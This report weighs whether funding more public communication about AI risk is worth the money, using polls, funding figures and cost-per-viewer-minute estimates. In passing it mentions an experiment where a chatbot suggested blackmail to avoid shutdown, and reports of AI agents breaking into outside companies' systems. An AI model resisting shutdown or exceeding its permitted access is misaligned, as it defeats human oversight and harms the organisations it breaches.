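# Judging whether more public communication about AI risk is worth funding

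## The decision and the concepts it needs

AI risk communication is content meant to inform the public about serious harms that advanced AI could cause, including loss of human control and human extinction. It includes YouTube explainers, podcasts, newsletters, books, documentaries and courses. People disagree about how likely these harms are. Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A funder who agrees with them has little reason to fund this content, but one who takes the danger seriously still has to decide how much of it to fund.

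Suppose a funder has $100,000. She can pay for another explainer video, pay for a content creator's place in a training programme, or put the money into something else, such as policy research. The sum is realistic. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for regulation of AI, plans to spend that much on creators every month. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) reports that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, spent about $126,000 on a single video for its channel AI in Context, including $75,200 in staff time. Other videos cost far less, so $100,000 might buy most of one polished production or several modest ones.

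### Average and marginal value

A funder can mostly look up only past figures, such as a channel's views and spending. Total results divided by total cost give the channel's average cost-effectiveness. A channel that has spent $200,000 and drawn 10 million views has averaged 50 views per dollar. Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of content or money, given everything that already exists. If the same channel's next video costs $100,000, covers a subject its audience knows well and draws 500,000 views, the new money buys 5 views per dollar, a tenth of the average. Views are used here as a proxy for good done, and a rather poor one. Abramovitch and Austin's estimates, in minutes watched and weighted for audience and message, are averages, and they concede that one should probably measure marginal value.

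The gap usually comes from diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less than the one before. A viewer who has seen nine videos about a chatbot that resorts to blackmail will mostly be reminded of what he already knows by a tenth. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes this pattern to people taking the best opportunities first, which leaves worse ones for later funding. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas but that increasing returns are more common inside single organisations. Both could hold here, since a young channel's videos may get better and cheaper to make with each one while the field around it becomes more crowded.

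The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant, including what viewers would have seen instead. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's YouTube science channel, which drew 1.8 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, so it could hardly have reached that audience on its own. But Green has also covered the subject unpaid. On his personal channel, he interviewed Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on how superintelligent AI could eradicate humanity. Some SciShow viewers would have met the argument there, so ControlAI's payment deserves credit only for reaching those who would not have.

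A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a piece of content should reduce risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site many people in this field use, Lucia sketched one for AI safety videos: money and time produce a video, people watch and share it, some of them change their minds, some of those donate or talk to policymakers, and risk falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more committed version in its 2024 communications strategy. MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. Its staff reason that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so public calls for regulation make it more likely. They also reasoned at the margin about MIRI's own role. Because many organisations were already making the diplomatic case, MIRI chose to speak bluntly, where it saw a gap, and left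 protests to groups already organising them.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Many funders in this field first choose among causes with a three-part test. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* sets it out for the largest of them, formerly named Open Philanthropy. Importance is how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention it gets from others, especially other major philanthropists. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress. 80,000 Hours turned the test into a product whose middle terms cancel:

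good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Let *I* be the value of solving the whole problem, *p(r)* the fraction of it that total resources *r* would solve, and *R* the resources already at work. The next dollar does *I × p′(R)* of good, where *p′* is the slope of *p*. That slope is the product of *R × p′(R)*, which is tractability, and *1/R*, which is neglectedness. If progress rises with the logarithm of resources, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, tractability is constant and the value of the next dollar is proportional to *1/R*, so doubling the resources halves that value.

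Funding for AI safety has more than doubled. The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. The figures are often best guesses and count some grants twice. If they are right, returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an average dollar added to the field in 2026 achieves a little under a third of what it did a year earlier. The totals cover research and policy as well as outreach, and the bulletin gives no separate total for communication.

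The test has a more basic limit for the funder with $100,000. Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation frameworks*, argued that it suits comparisons between causes but works poorly for choosing among projects within one, where it is better to estimate marginal impact directly. Part of the trouble is how problems are defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and almost any video proposal looks neglected if its niche is defined narrowly enough. Neglect is also a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons.

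Manifund's *Scaling public understanding of AI alignment and existential risk* shows how easily people can confuse the two levels, the field's need for outreach and the merit of a particular project. On this grant page, a creator proposed to switch his channel from AI business to AI safety. One supporter wrote that the field underinvests in broad outreach, and added that they had no particular knowledge of the channel's quality. The supporter may well be right about outreach, but what the grant adds still depends on the channel.

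### What a video is for

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) builds on Chen's distinction between three ways a video on AI safety could matter. A video can introduce people to the topic, move them to act (by writing to a politician, changing career or donating), or inform people who already work in the field. Trazzi, who makes such videos himself, thinks it makes little sense to rank them all on one scale.

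Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested blackmail as a way to avoid shutdown. The video flopped at first, but after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views. The video was an enormous success as an introduction for strangers, but it offers nothing to a researcher who has read the paper. A long technical interview with an alignment researcher may save other researchers days of reading, but it will lose almost everyone else. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research nonprofit Palisade Research, told a room of creators in Berkeley that people outside the field don't understand terms such as "mesa-optimizers".

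A video with more views can also prompt fewer people to act. In May 2025 the channel Siliconversations released a video about emailing one's representatives using a tool from ControlAI. Trazzi says it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations drew 1.4 million views but, he believes, far fewer emails. He attributes the difference to the first video's exclusive focus on sending the email. That is plausible, but the two channels have different audiences, and his claim about the second video rests on conversations with the people involved. Still, if he is roughly right, a funder who wants people to email legislators should prefer the first video, while one who wants to introduce people to AI risk should prefer the second.

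Some actions are easier to trace to a video than others. An email leaves a record within minutes, but a career change can take years, and the person may never click a link that connects it to a video. When Abramovitch and Austin asked around about AI safety YouTubers, nearly everyone named Robert Miles first, and a few people said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of him, which view counts would not have shown.

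People disagree about which purpose still lacks content. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, sees a "massive awareness gap" among the public. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, in effect disagrees. He says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't feel that it matters more than other issues. The difference matters because, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), strong regulation of AI is popular but ranks low among public concerns, and elites and institutions mostly determine policy on low-ranking issues. The two views may be compatible, because people can worry about AI without worrying about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after job losses and effects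 on relationships. If Wiblin is right, though, another general warning to people who already agree is worth little, and content that makes them care more or gives them something to do is worth much more.

### From institutions to the mass public

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, rich backers from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade trying to convince influential institutions that AI might threaten human survival. Advocates took jobs in AI companies, think tanks and government. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (Key, 2025) called this the "inside game". Its results included President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Transformer, which published Key's article, reported that the Trump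 administration later rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Voters began to look like a stronger ally than insiders after August 2025, when a network of political committees with more than $100 million, backed by investors and AI executives, set out to support candidates who favoured the industry.

MIRI shifted towards public communication in 2024, and others soon followed. In 2025 FLI launched its Digital Media Accelerator, which has since funded 30 projects, and late that year it gathered hundreds of prominent signatories for a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In February 2026 it paid for an $8 million American advertising campaign. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) describes two advertisements from the campaign, which appeal to childhood and to work, so some of this outreach is only loosely connected to extinction. A documentary,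 *The AI Doc*, came out in 2026, and the Frame Fellowship began training established creators. In October the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three more initiatives within about a week, aimed at creators and the music industry, among others.

In September 2025, the researcher Anton Leicht argued against building a popular movement around AI risk because it would probably adopt oversimplified messages and confuse the policy debate.

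Producers now include specialist channels (such as those of Miles and Spartz), advocacy groups that make their own content, and general creators who accept sponsorship for a single episode. Their funders also vary. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* favours creators who already have a following and can bring the subject to new audiences. Coefficient Giving has made larger grants, including, by Abramovitch and Austin's count, about $2.8 million to Rational Animations, while Manifund handles many small ones. Conventional foundations have taken a different approach. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $3 million for a civics project on AI that begins in public libraries. Some producers hardly need donors, such as the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which earns substantial revenue from sponsors.

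### What another piece is worth

Whether all this amounts to plenty depends on where one looks. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 forum post, says the field has many papers but still relatively little clear material for lay people. In the Manifund proposal *AI safety YouTube channel*, a physicist who used to work at Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, asks for money to build the "Veritasium for AI safety". Advocates have also been approaching Veritasium's hosts.

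Showing a finished video to another million people costs almost nothing, and other creators can retell its contents within days, but the time people have for watching doesn't grow to match. From talking to viewers, Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety content on YouTube tend to subscribe to all the channels, so several videos on one idea may reach much the same audience. Repetition can still be useful. Trazzi took in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, through an interview, the full text and then two videos, and says that each added something, but he was already interested enough to seek out all four. The funder with $100,000 has to work out how much one more piece is worth when many already exist and a viewer may have seen several of them or may never choose to watch one.

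## Taking stock of existing coverage and choosing an audience

Before paying for another video, the funder with $100,000 needs to know how close its audience is to saturation, the point at which more content on a topic adds little for that audience. She can't judge this from the number of videos already online. Ten explainers written for programmers may never reach a retired teacher, who may have picked up the main argument from the evening news anyway. So she has to choose an audience, at least provisionally, before she can tell whether it is saturated.

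### Measuring how crowded an audience is

The easiest step is for a funder to list everything her chosen audience could have seen in the past year. For each channel, newsletter or podcast, she notes the number of pieces, their length, who paid for them, and the median views per piece. The median is better than the mean because one hit can account for most of a channel's views. The list needs to include outlets that cover AI only occasionally. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a single paid collaboration by ControlAI drew 1.6 million views in 2025 and that the trailer for *The AI Doc* has drawn 5.8 million. A funder who listed only the channels of AI safety organisations would miss nearly all of these views.

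Spending is harder to estimate. Funders' announcements give a starting figure, but grantees don't always spend the money in the year it was announced, and two funders may each list the same project. Grants to creators can also be a smaller part of the total than advertising. At $100,000 a month, FLI's accelerator would take more than six years to spend the $8 million FLI put into its advertising campaign. Dividing spending by audience size makes it easier to compare projects. That campaign cost about 3 cents per American adult, while spending $100,000 to brief the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators would cost about $13.50 per legislator.

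Next she has to find out what the audience already knows, usually with a survey. The first question should be open, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", because a list of dangers gives respondents answers they might not have thought of. The interviewer should wait until after that to ask whether they have heard that AI could escape human control, what they think that means, where they heard it and how much it matters to them compared with other issues. People will readily give a pollster an opinion on something they have never considered, so asking them to explain the idea tests their knowledge better than asking whether they agree with it.

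For a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a share *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a share near one half, that is 3.1 percentage points. Two such surveys must differ by about 4.4 points for the change to be distinguishable from chance. Real polls have larger margins because pollsters weight their respondents to match the population. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters. National polls also include too few members of any narrow group to measure its views reliably, so a funder interested in nurses or pastors will have to buy her own sample.

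The last check is whether the channels share viewers. YouTube shows channel owners which other channels their audience watches, so a funder can ask applicants for that data. She can also survey one channel's viewers about the others. Comparing the names of commenters is free but probably overstates the overlap, since commenters tend to be the keenest viewers. If 70% of a proposed channel's viewers already watch Species, Drew Spartz's channel, she will mostly be paying for repetition. The overlap is probably much lower for Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT and covers AI mainly through work and jobs. According to the Inquirer, about 70% of her audience are women, and it includes people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

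### What Americans already believe

National polls are a free substitute for part of this survey, at least in the United States, where most polling on AI risk takes place. They are better at showing public attitudes at one moment than changes over time because, as Our World in Data points out, long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare.

In one of the few repeated survey questions, YouGov asks people how worried they are, if at all, that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. YouGov found 43% that November, and MarketingProfs reported 36% by the end of 2024. Nobody had refuted the argument for extinction risk in the meantime, so much of the early concern was probably shallow. Concern then rose between March and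 the middle of 2025, according to YouGov. The latest figures, in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, show a split that did not exist in 2023. Concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but has barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

Other pollsters have worded the extinction question differently, with very different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that about a quarter of respondents expect extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that almost three quarters were concerned. A Politico poll, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes in detail, found a share between those two.

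| Poll | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 19% very, 27% somewhat |
| YouGov | November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 18% very, 25% somewhat |
| MarketingProfs, on YouGov | Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% very or somewhat |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of human extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
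| The Blaze, on Politico | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Much of the spread comes from wording. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can say he is very concerned about it, and can agree even more easily with Quinnipiac's wording that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but he would say no if asked whether extinction is likely. Politico's headline figure of 63% includes people who chose "moderate". Timing may explain some of the rest, since Jain's poll came before the summer's news about AI agents and the other two 2026 polls came after it. A funder who wants a baseline should use one of these questions, word for word, in every survey.

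Broader unease about AI rose early and then leveled off. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52%, although it is still rising among adults under 30. The latest survey, in June 2026, sampled 3,488 adults (SSRS, 2026). The overall share has not visibly changed as funded outreach grew during 2025 and 2026. However, a question about daily life is poorly suited to detecting an effect of outreach, because someone persuaded that superintelligence is dangerous may still like using a chatbot.

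Support for AI regulation is high under nearly any question wording. In a spring survey of 1,099 adults by YouGov (2026), 75% wanted more regulation, including 48% who wanted much more. According to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), 72% wanted more regulation in September 2024, up 15 points from a year earlier. If the questions are comparable, most of the growth came before the recent wave of videos.

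Most people still support AI regulation when pollsters mention a downside. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The majority is smaller when the alternative sounds attractive. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered.

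A video meant mainly to convince Americans that AI needs rules is aimed at people who mostly agree already. They have much less faith that anyone will write good rules. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports, from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, that 67% distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust companies. A piece explaining how a specific safety standard would work may add more than another arguing that standards are necessary.

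### Concern and priority

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026) that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He brought up *The Terminator* without much prompting, then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is aware of the danger, but it isn't a priority for him and he sees nothing he can do about it.

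Jain's poll measured this gap in a single sample. 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Roughly 2% did both, while a quarter thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. The poll doesn't show why. Some respondents may think extinction is far off, some may see no way to prevent it, and some may not have meant their answer seriously. A funder would want different content for each of these groups, and a few follow-up questions in her own survey would help her choose.

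The Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI fits this pattern. Existential risk also ranks low in related surveys, though not always last. YouGov found that 41% of Americans worry that some technology will end the human race, while 84% worry about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. AI ranks low too when people choose the three most likely causes of human extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 55% of Americans named nuclear war and 34% named climate change. Across several Western countries, YouGov found that only 9–16% named robots or AI. But which concern comes last depends on what else is on the list. When Clearer Thinking compared 16 concerns about AI, the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

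A low ranking could mean that people haven't heard a good case for existential risk, or that they have heard it and aren't moved. More content might help in the first case, and message tests can help show which explanation is right. In November 2025 Seismic, working with the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, reported that existential-risk messages performed worst of all the themes they tested, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best at mobilising people. This is evidence against the idea that people would respond if only they heard the warning. However, the least effective message in a test may still have some effect, and the test predates the incidents of 2026, which provided some concrete examples for existential-risk messages to use.

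A funder may also be able to get the policies she wants without changing that ranking. Engagious (2026), a research firm, tested messages about six policies, and respondents supported the policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The measures it lists include a compulsory "kill switch" for crises and stronger export controls on AI chips. A funder who wants those may not need the public to fear extinction. Voters would have to give up far more for the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, and it isn't obvious that they would do so for the sake of jobs or children's wellbeing alone.

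### Coverage that funders get free

In 2026, AI risk repeatedly made the news without anyone needing a grant to make a video about it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations. In September, The Blaze reported that current and former Anthropic employees had warned that AI could kill everyone, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a forum in Washington that month at which Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both argued for a stronger response to AI. Pollsters then asked the public about these events, and the results also made headlines.

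The effect on opinion is not very clear. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, reported in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. When Quinnipiac asked the same question after the summer, at the end of September, the figure was 53%. The share who think AI is developing too fast doesn't show a jump either. It was 71% for YouGov (2026) in May and 64% in the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in October, but these pollsters use different methods, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the share fell.

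However, YouGov published two articles in September headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, the second after a week of warnings in the news. Perhaps the events made people more worried about catastrophe without changing what they expect from AI in their own lives. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but very few wanted to stop AI development altogether, which is consistent with that explanation.

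Polls measure coverage slowly and indirectly. A funder can count the news articles containing a fixed set of phrases in each of the eight weeks before and after an incident, and track search interest over the same period with Google Trends, which reports it on a relative scale from 0 to 100. If interest returns to its old level within a month, the news reached many people once, and further coverage would have to come from others. If interest settles at a higher level, last year's estimate of what viewers would otherwise have seen is out of date.

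A funder adds little to public awareness by paying for a general warning that comes out in the week of a major incident, because every newspaper is already carrying the same message. A clear explanation of the incident may be more useful that week than at any other time, because people are looking for one. A creator who can publish within days can meet that demand, but a polished production that takes months will probably miss it.

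### Paid messages from the other side

Groups that want less regulation are also approaching creators. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED into Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fundraising network backed by technology investors and executives. The nonprofit's campaign first had influencers praise American AI in ordinary lifestyle posts. Marketing agencies then reportedly offered creators thousands of dollars per video to warn about China's progress.

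A larger operation came to light in November 2026. Philip Dowdell traced shortened links in X posts for Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by the Midas Project, a watchdog. He found that a marketing firm, Urban Legend, had likely paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles about AI. He counted at least two dozen AI-related campaigns over more than a year, and only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. The evidence is circumstantial, since most posts carried no disclosure and Urban Legend declined to comment, but the tracking links are fairly specific. The firm's terms, archived in 2023, promised creators a fee for each tracked action, such as a click or sign-up.

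These posts should not be subtracted from the safety side's total. Their most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about selling chips to China, so few viewers will come away with a view on whether AI could escape human control. The posts compete more directly on policy, where they can appeal to a belief many viewers already hold, since CBS News found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China. A video on extinction doesn't answer the argument about China, so the inventory should record what each opposing message claims as well as how many people saw it.

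The total spent on these campaigns is unknown, so it can't be compared precisely with FLI's $8 million. A creator with a standing offer of several thousand dollars per video from the industry's side may well charge everyone else more, including the funder.

### Which audience is neglected?

A 2026 comparison uses scale, neglectedness and tractability to rate the three audiences that people in the field usually have in mind. The ratings are one person's judgement and are not based on scores.

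| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | High, but mostly through policymakers | Highest of the three | Uncertain |
| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, for those with access |
| Staff of leading AI laboratories | Very high per person | Low | Low, because commercial incentives hold them back |

On one view, a few hundred people make the most important decisions at the laboratories, and they have heard the arguments many times. Competition between companies stops them from acting, and another article won't change that. Policymakers have a growing set of institutes and fellowships for them, while the public, on this view, has almost nothing comparable. The public is easy to inform, but whether its opinions change policy is disputed.

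The claim that the public is the most neglected audience rests partly on a comparison with global investment in AI, about $250 billion in 2024, of which safety work supposedly receives well under a tenth of a percent. But the roughly $550 million in safety funding that grantmakers reported for 2025 would already be about 0.2% of that sum. The comparison is also irrelevant, because investment in data centres doesn't measure how many people have heard about AI risk. A better comparison is with everything else that informs the same audience, including the news.

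The claim holds up well for spending per person, since the field spends only a few cents per American adult, far less than it spends on each legislator or laboratory employee. It is harder to accept for awareness. In polls, 73% of the public worry about AI's threat to human survival and about three quarters want more regulation, so the public has heard at least the outline of the message. But people don't see the issue as a priority, and spending more on the same general warnings would not obviously change that.

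"The public" is too broad an audience to be useful. Conservatives look more neglected than liberals, because their concern about extinction hasn't risen since 2023 and because Urban Legend's influencers are mostly on the right. Some messages also fail with conservatives. When Engagious argued to respondents that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it, liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, so the divide may be specific to extinction or fairly recent.

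A funder needs to know how easily a group can be persuaded, as well as how many of its members are unpersuaded. Suppose a video reaches 100,000 liberals, of whom 39,000 are not yet concerned about extinction, and changes the minds of 2% of those, or 780 people. Among 100,000 conservatives, 56,000 are not yet concerned, but if the same video persuades only 1% of them, that is 560 people. The percentages persuaded are invented, and a conservative presenter might easily reverse the result. The funder can test this before she commits the whole $100,000 by showing a draft to a few hundred people from each group.

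## Counting the attention that money buys

Once the funder with $100,000 has chosen an audience, she can estimate how much of its attention the money would buy. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Austin published a method for doing this, which Abramovitch believed was the first public attempt in AI safety. They modelled it on GiveWell, an organisation that publishes its estimates of what charities achieve per dollar. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

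QAVM per dollar = (views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*) ÷ cost

Multiplying a video's views by its length and the share of it watched gives viewer-minutes. The three *Q* factors score the audience, the fidelity of the message and its alignment with the funder's aims. These scores are largely a matter of judgement, and readers can copy the spreadsheet and enter their own.

### Minutes and costs

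YouTube publishes the length and view count of every video, and a short program can collect both for a whole channel. YouTube doesn't publish the average share of a video that viewers watch, so Abramovitch and Austin asked creators for that figure and assumed 33% where they had no answer. Suppose the funder's $100,000 pays for a 20-minute video that draws 500,000 views. If viewers watch 33% of it on average, that makes 500,000 × 20 × 0.33 = 3.3 million viewer-minutes, or 33 viewer-minutes per dollar.

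The cost includes unpaid work, because a creator who works for nothing could be earning money elsewhere. Drew Spartz had spent $100,000 on all the videos on the channel Species, and the cost estimate includes another $100,000 for roughly a year of his time. If unpaid work weren't counted, a channel could improve its score by not paying its staff for a few months, but it would lose that improvement as soon as it applied for a grant to cover salaries.

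Abramovitch's formula subtracts advertising and sponsorship revenue from a channel's cost. He put the cost of the podcast Cognitive Revolution at $750,000 over two years, most of it for the host's time, and its revenue at $500,000. That leaves $250,000, so each minute looks as if it cost a third of what it did. Subtracting revenue is reasonable for a donor who only has to cover the shortfall, but the ratio stops making sense as the shortfall approaches zero. A channel one dollar short of breaking even would have an enormous score, and a profitable one would have a negative score. Abramovitch concedes that Cognitive Revolution somewhat breaks his formula. For a channel like that, a funder learns more by asking what a grant would let it make that it wouldn't make otherwise.

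### Scoring the minutes

| Factor | What scores 1 | Usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Audience (*Qa*) | A person chosen at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity (*Qf*) | The average AI safety video by Robert Miles | 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment (*Qm*) | The message the funder most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

The audience score rises with a viewer's influence, resources or potential. An audience consisting only of the President of the United States might score a billion. To score fidelity, the funder asks how many minutes of the proposed video she would trade for one minute of Miles. If the answer is four, the score is 0.25. The alignment score depends on what she wants. If she mainly wants people to change careers and values a call to pause AI half as much, a video calling for a pause scores 0.5. A video with the exact opposite of her message scores −1, so every minute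 of it counts as harm. Abramovitch and Austin also include the importance of the message in fidelity, which overlaps with alignment, so a careless funder could count her dislike of a message twice.

If the funder scores her 20-minute video at 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for alignment, each minute watched counts as 1.6 minutes, and the video yields about 53 QAVM per dollar. The authors estimate that good AI safety channels achieve 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, or 2.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted attention. With the same scores, her video would need about 1.4 million views to reach the bottom of that range.

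The audience score is the hardest to defend with evidence. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience 12 and Rational Animations' audience 4, largely because everyone he informally surveyed named Miles first. Most of the roughly 50 people he asked were at Mox, a community space in San Francisco, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Trazzi, whose own channels did badly in the ranking, objected that if promising people tend to know Miles, it doesn't follow that the typical person watching Miles is promising. In an earlier comment, Abramovitch had also cited three people who told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles, which is better evidence but concerns very few of Miles's viewers.

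Spartz suggested using advertising prices as a more objective measure of an audience. He earned roughly $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, and he thinks views of short clips are worth 10 to 100 times less to advertisers. Trazzi reported $14.80 per thousand for his long interviews. But advertisers want people who will buy things. Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, and advertisers would presumably pay more for the developer. Prices are therefore useful mainly as a check when two similar channels have very different audience scores.

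Even if the study scored every minute perfectly, those minutes would only be a means to an end. One reader of the study compared counting QAVM to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the cases of malaria they prevent.

### Two videos by 80,000 Hours

The best public cost and viewing figures for individual videos come from AI in Context. 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos* (2025) covers a video on the AI 2027 scenario, released in July 2025, and an October video about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Including staff time, the AI 2027 video cost about $160,000 and had drawn about 1.4 million watch hours by December. The Grok video cost about $174,000 and had drawn about 419,000 watch hours.

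Multiplying hours by 60 and dividing by cost gives viewer-minutes per dollar:

- AI 2027: 1,400,000 × 60 ÷ $160,000 = 525, or about $0.11 an hour.
- Grok: 419,000 × 60 ÷ $174,000 = 144, or about $0.42 an hour.

80,000 Hours puts the cost of the Grok video at $0.39 per viewer-hour, slightly less than its own totals imply. At that rate, each dollar would have bought 154 viewer-minutes. The gap is too small to affect a decision and could come from rough inputs. The head of the video programme assumed that the Grok video took about as many staff hours as the AI 2027 video and didn't ask her colleagues again.

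The AI 2027 figures also allow a check on the formula. The video is 34 minutes long and had 8.9 million views, and viewers watched 29% of it on average, which gives 88 million viewer-minutes. The reported watch time is 84 million, which is close enough given the rounding. The QAVM study's default of 33% would have given 100 million, about a fifth more than the reported figure.

The bigger discrepancy is in the cost of the AI 2027 video, which Abramovitch and Austin put at $126,000. Both accounts give direct costs of about $50,000, so the difference must come almost entirely from how they valued 80,000 Hours' staff time. If both figures cover the roughly 450 hours in the retrospective, the hourly rate was $167 in the study and about $244 in the retrospective. At the lower cost, the video received 667 viewer-minutes per dollar. Neither figure is wrong, but a funder comparing two channels should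 use the same hourly rate for both.

### What else the money could buy

Abramovitch and Austin compare their results with three simple ways to buy attention. The first is to pay people to watch. Average income worldwide is about $12,000 a year, or $6 an hour, so a dollar buys 10 minutes. The second is YouTube advertising, which costs about 3 cents per view of roughly 15 seconds, or 12 cents a minute. The third is a Super Bowl ad. A 30-second spot in 2025 cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, for a total of 60 million viewer-minutes.

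| Purchase | Price | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 video | about $160,000 | 525 |
| Grok video | about $174,000 | 144 |
| Paying people to watch | $6 an hour | 10 |
| YouTube advertising | $0.12 a minute | 8 |
| Super Bowl spot | $8 million | 7.5 |

Rounding the Super Bowl figure up to 8 and multiplying it by 3, because the audience is mostly American, gives 24 QAVM per dollar. Comparing 24, or the unadjusted 8 and 10, with the 150 to 300 of good channels isn't quite fair. The channels' figures include audience scores of at least 2, while YouTube advertising gets no such bonus, even though an advertiser can choose to reach only Americans or only students. In unadjusted minutes, the AI 2027 video did about 65 times better than YouTube advertising and the Grok video about 18 times better. These are still very large advantages, and the benchmarks leave out the cost of producing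 an ad. People who click on a video have also chosen to watch it, unlike most people who see an ad.

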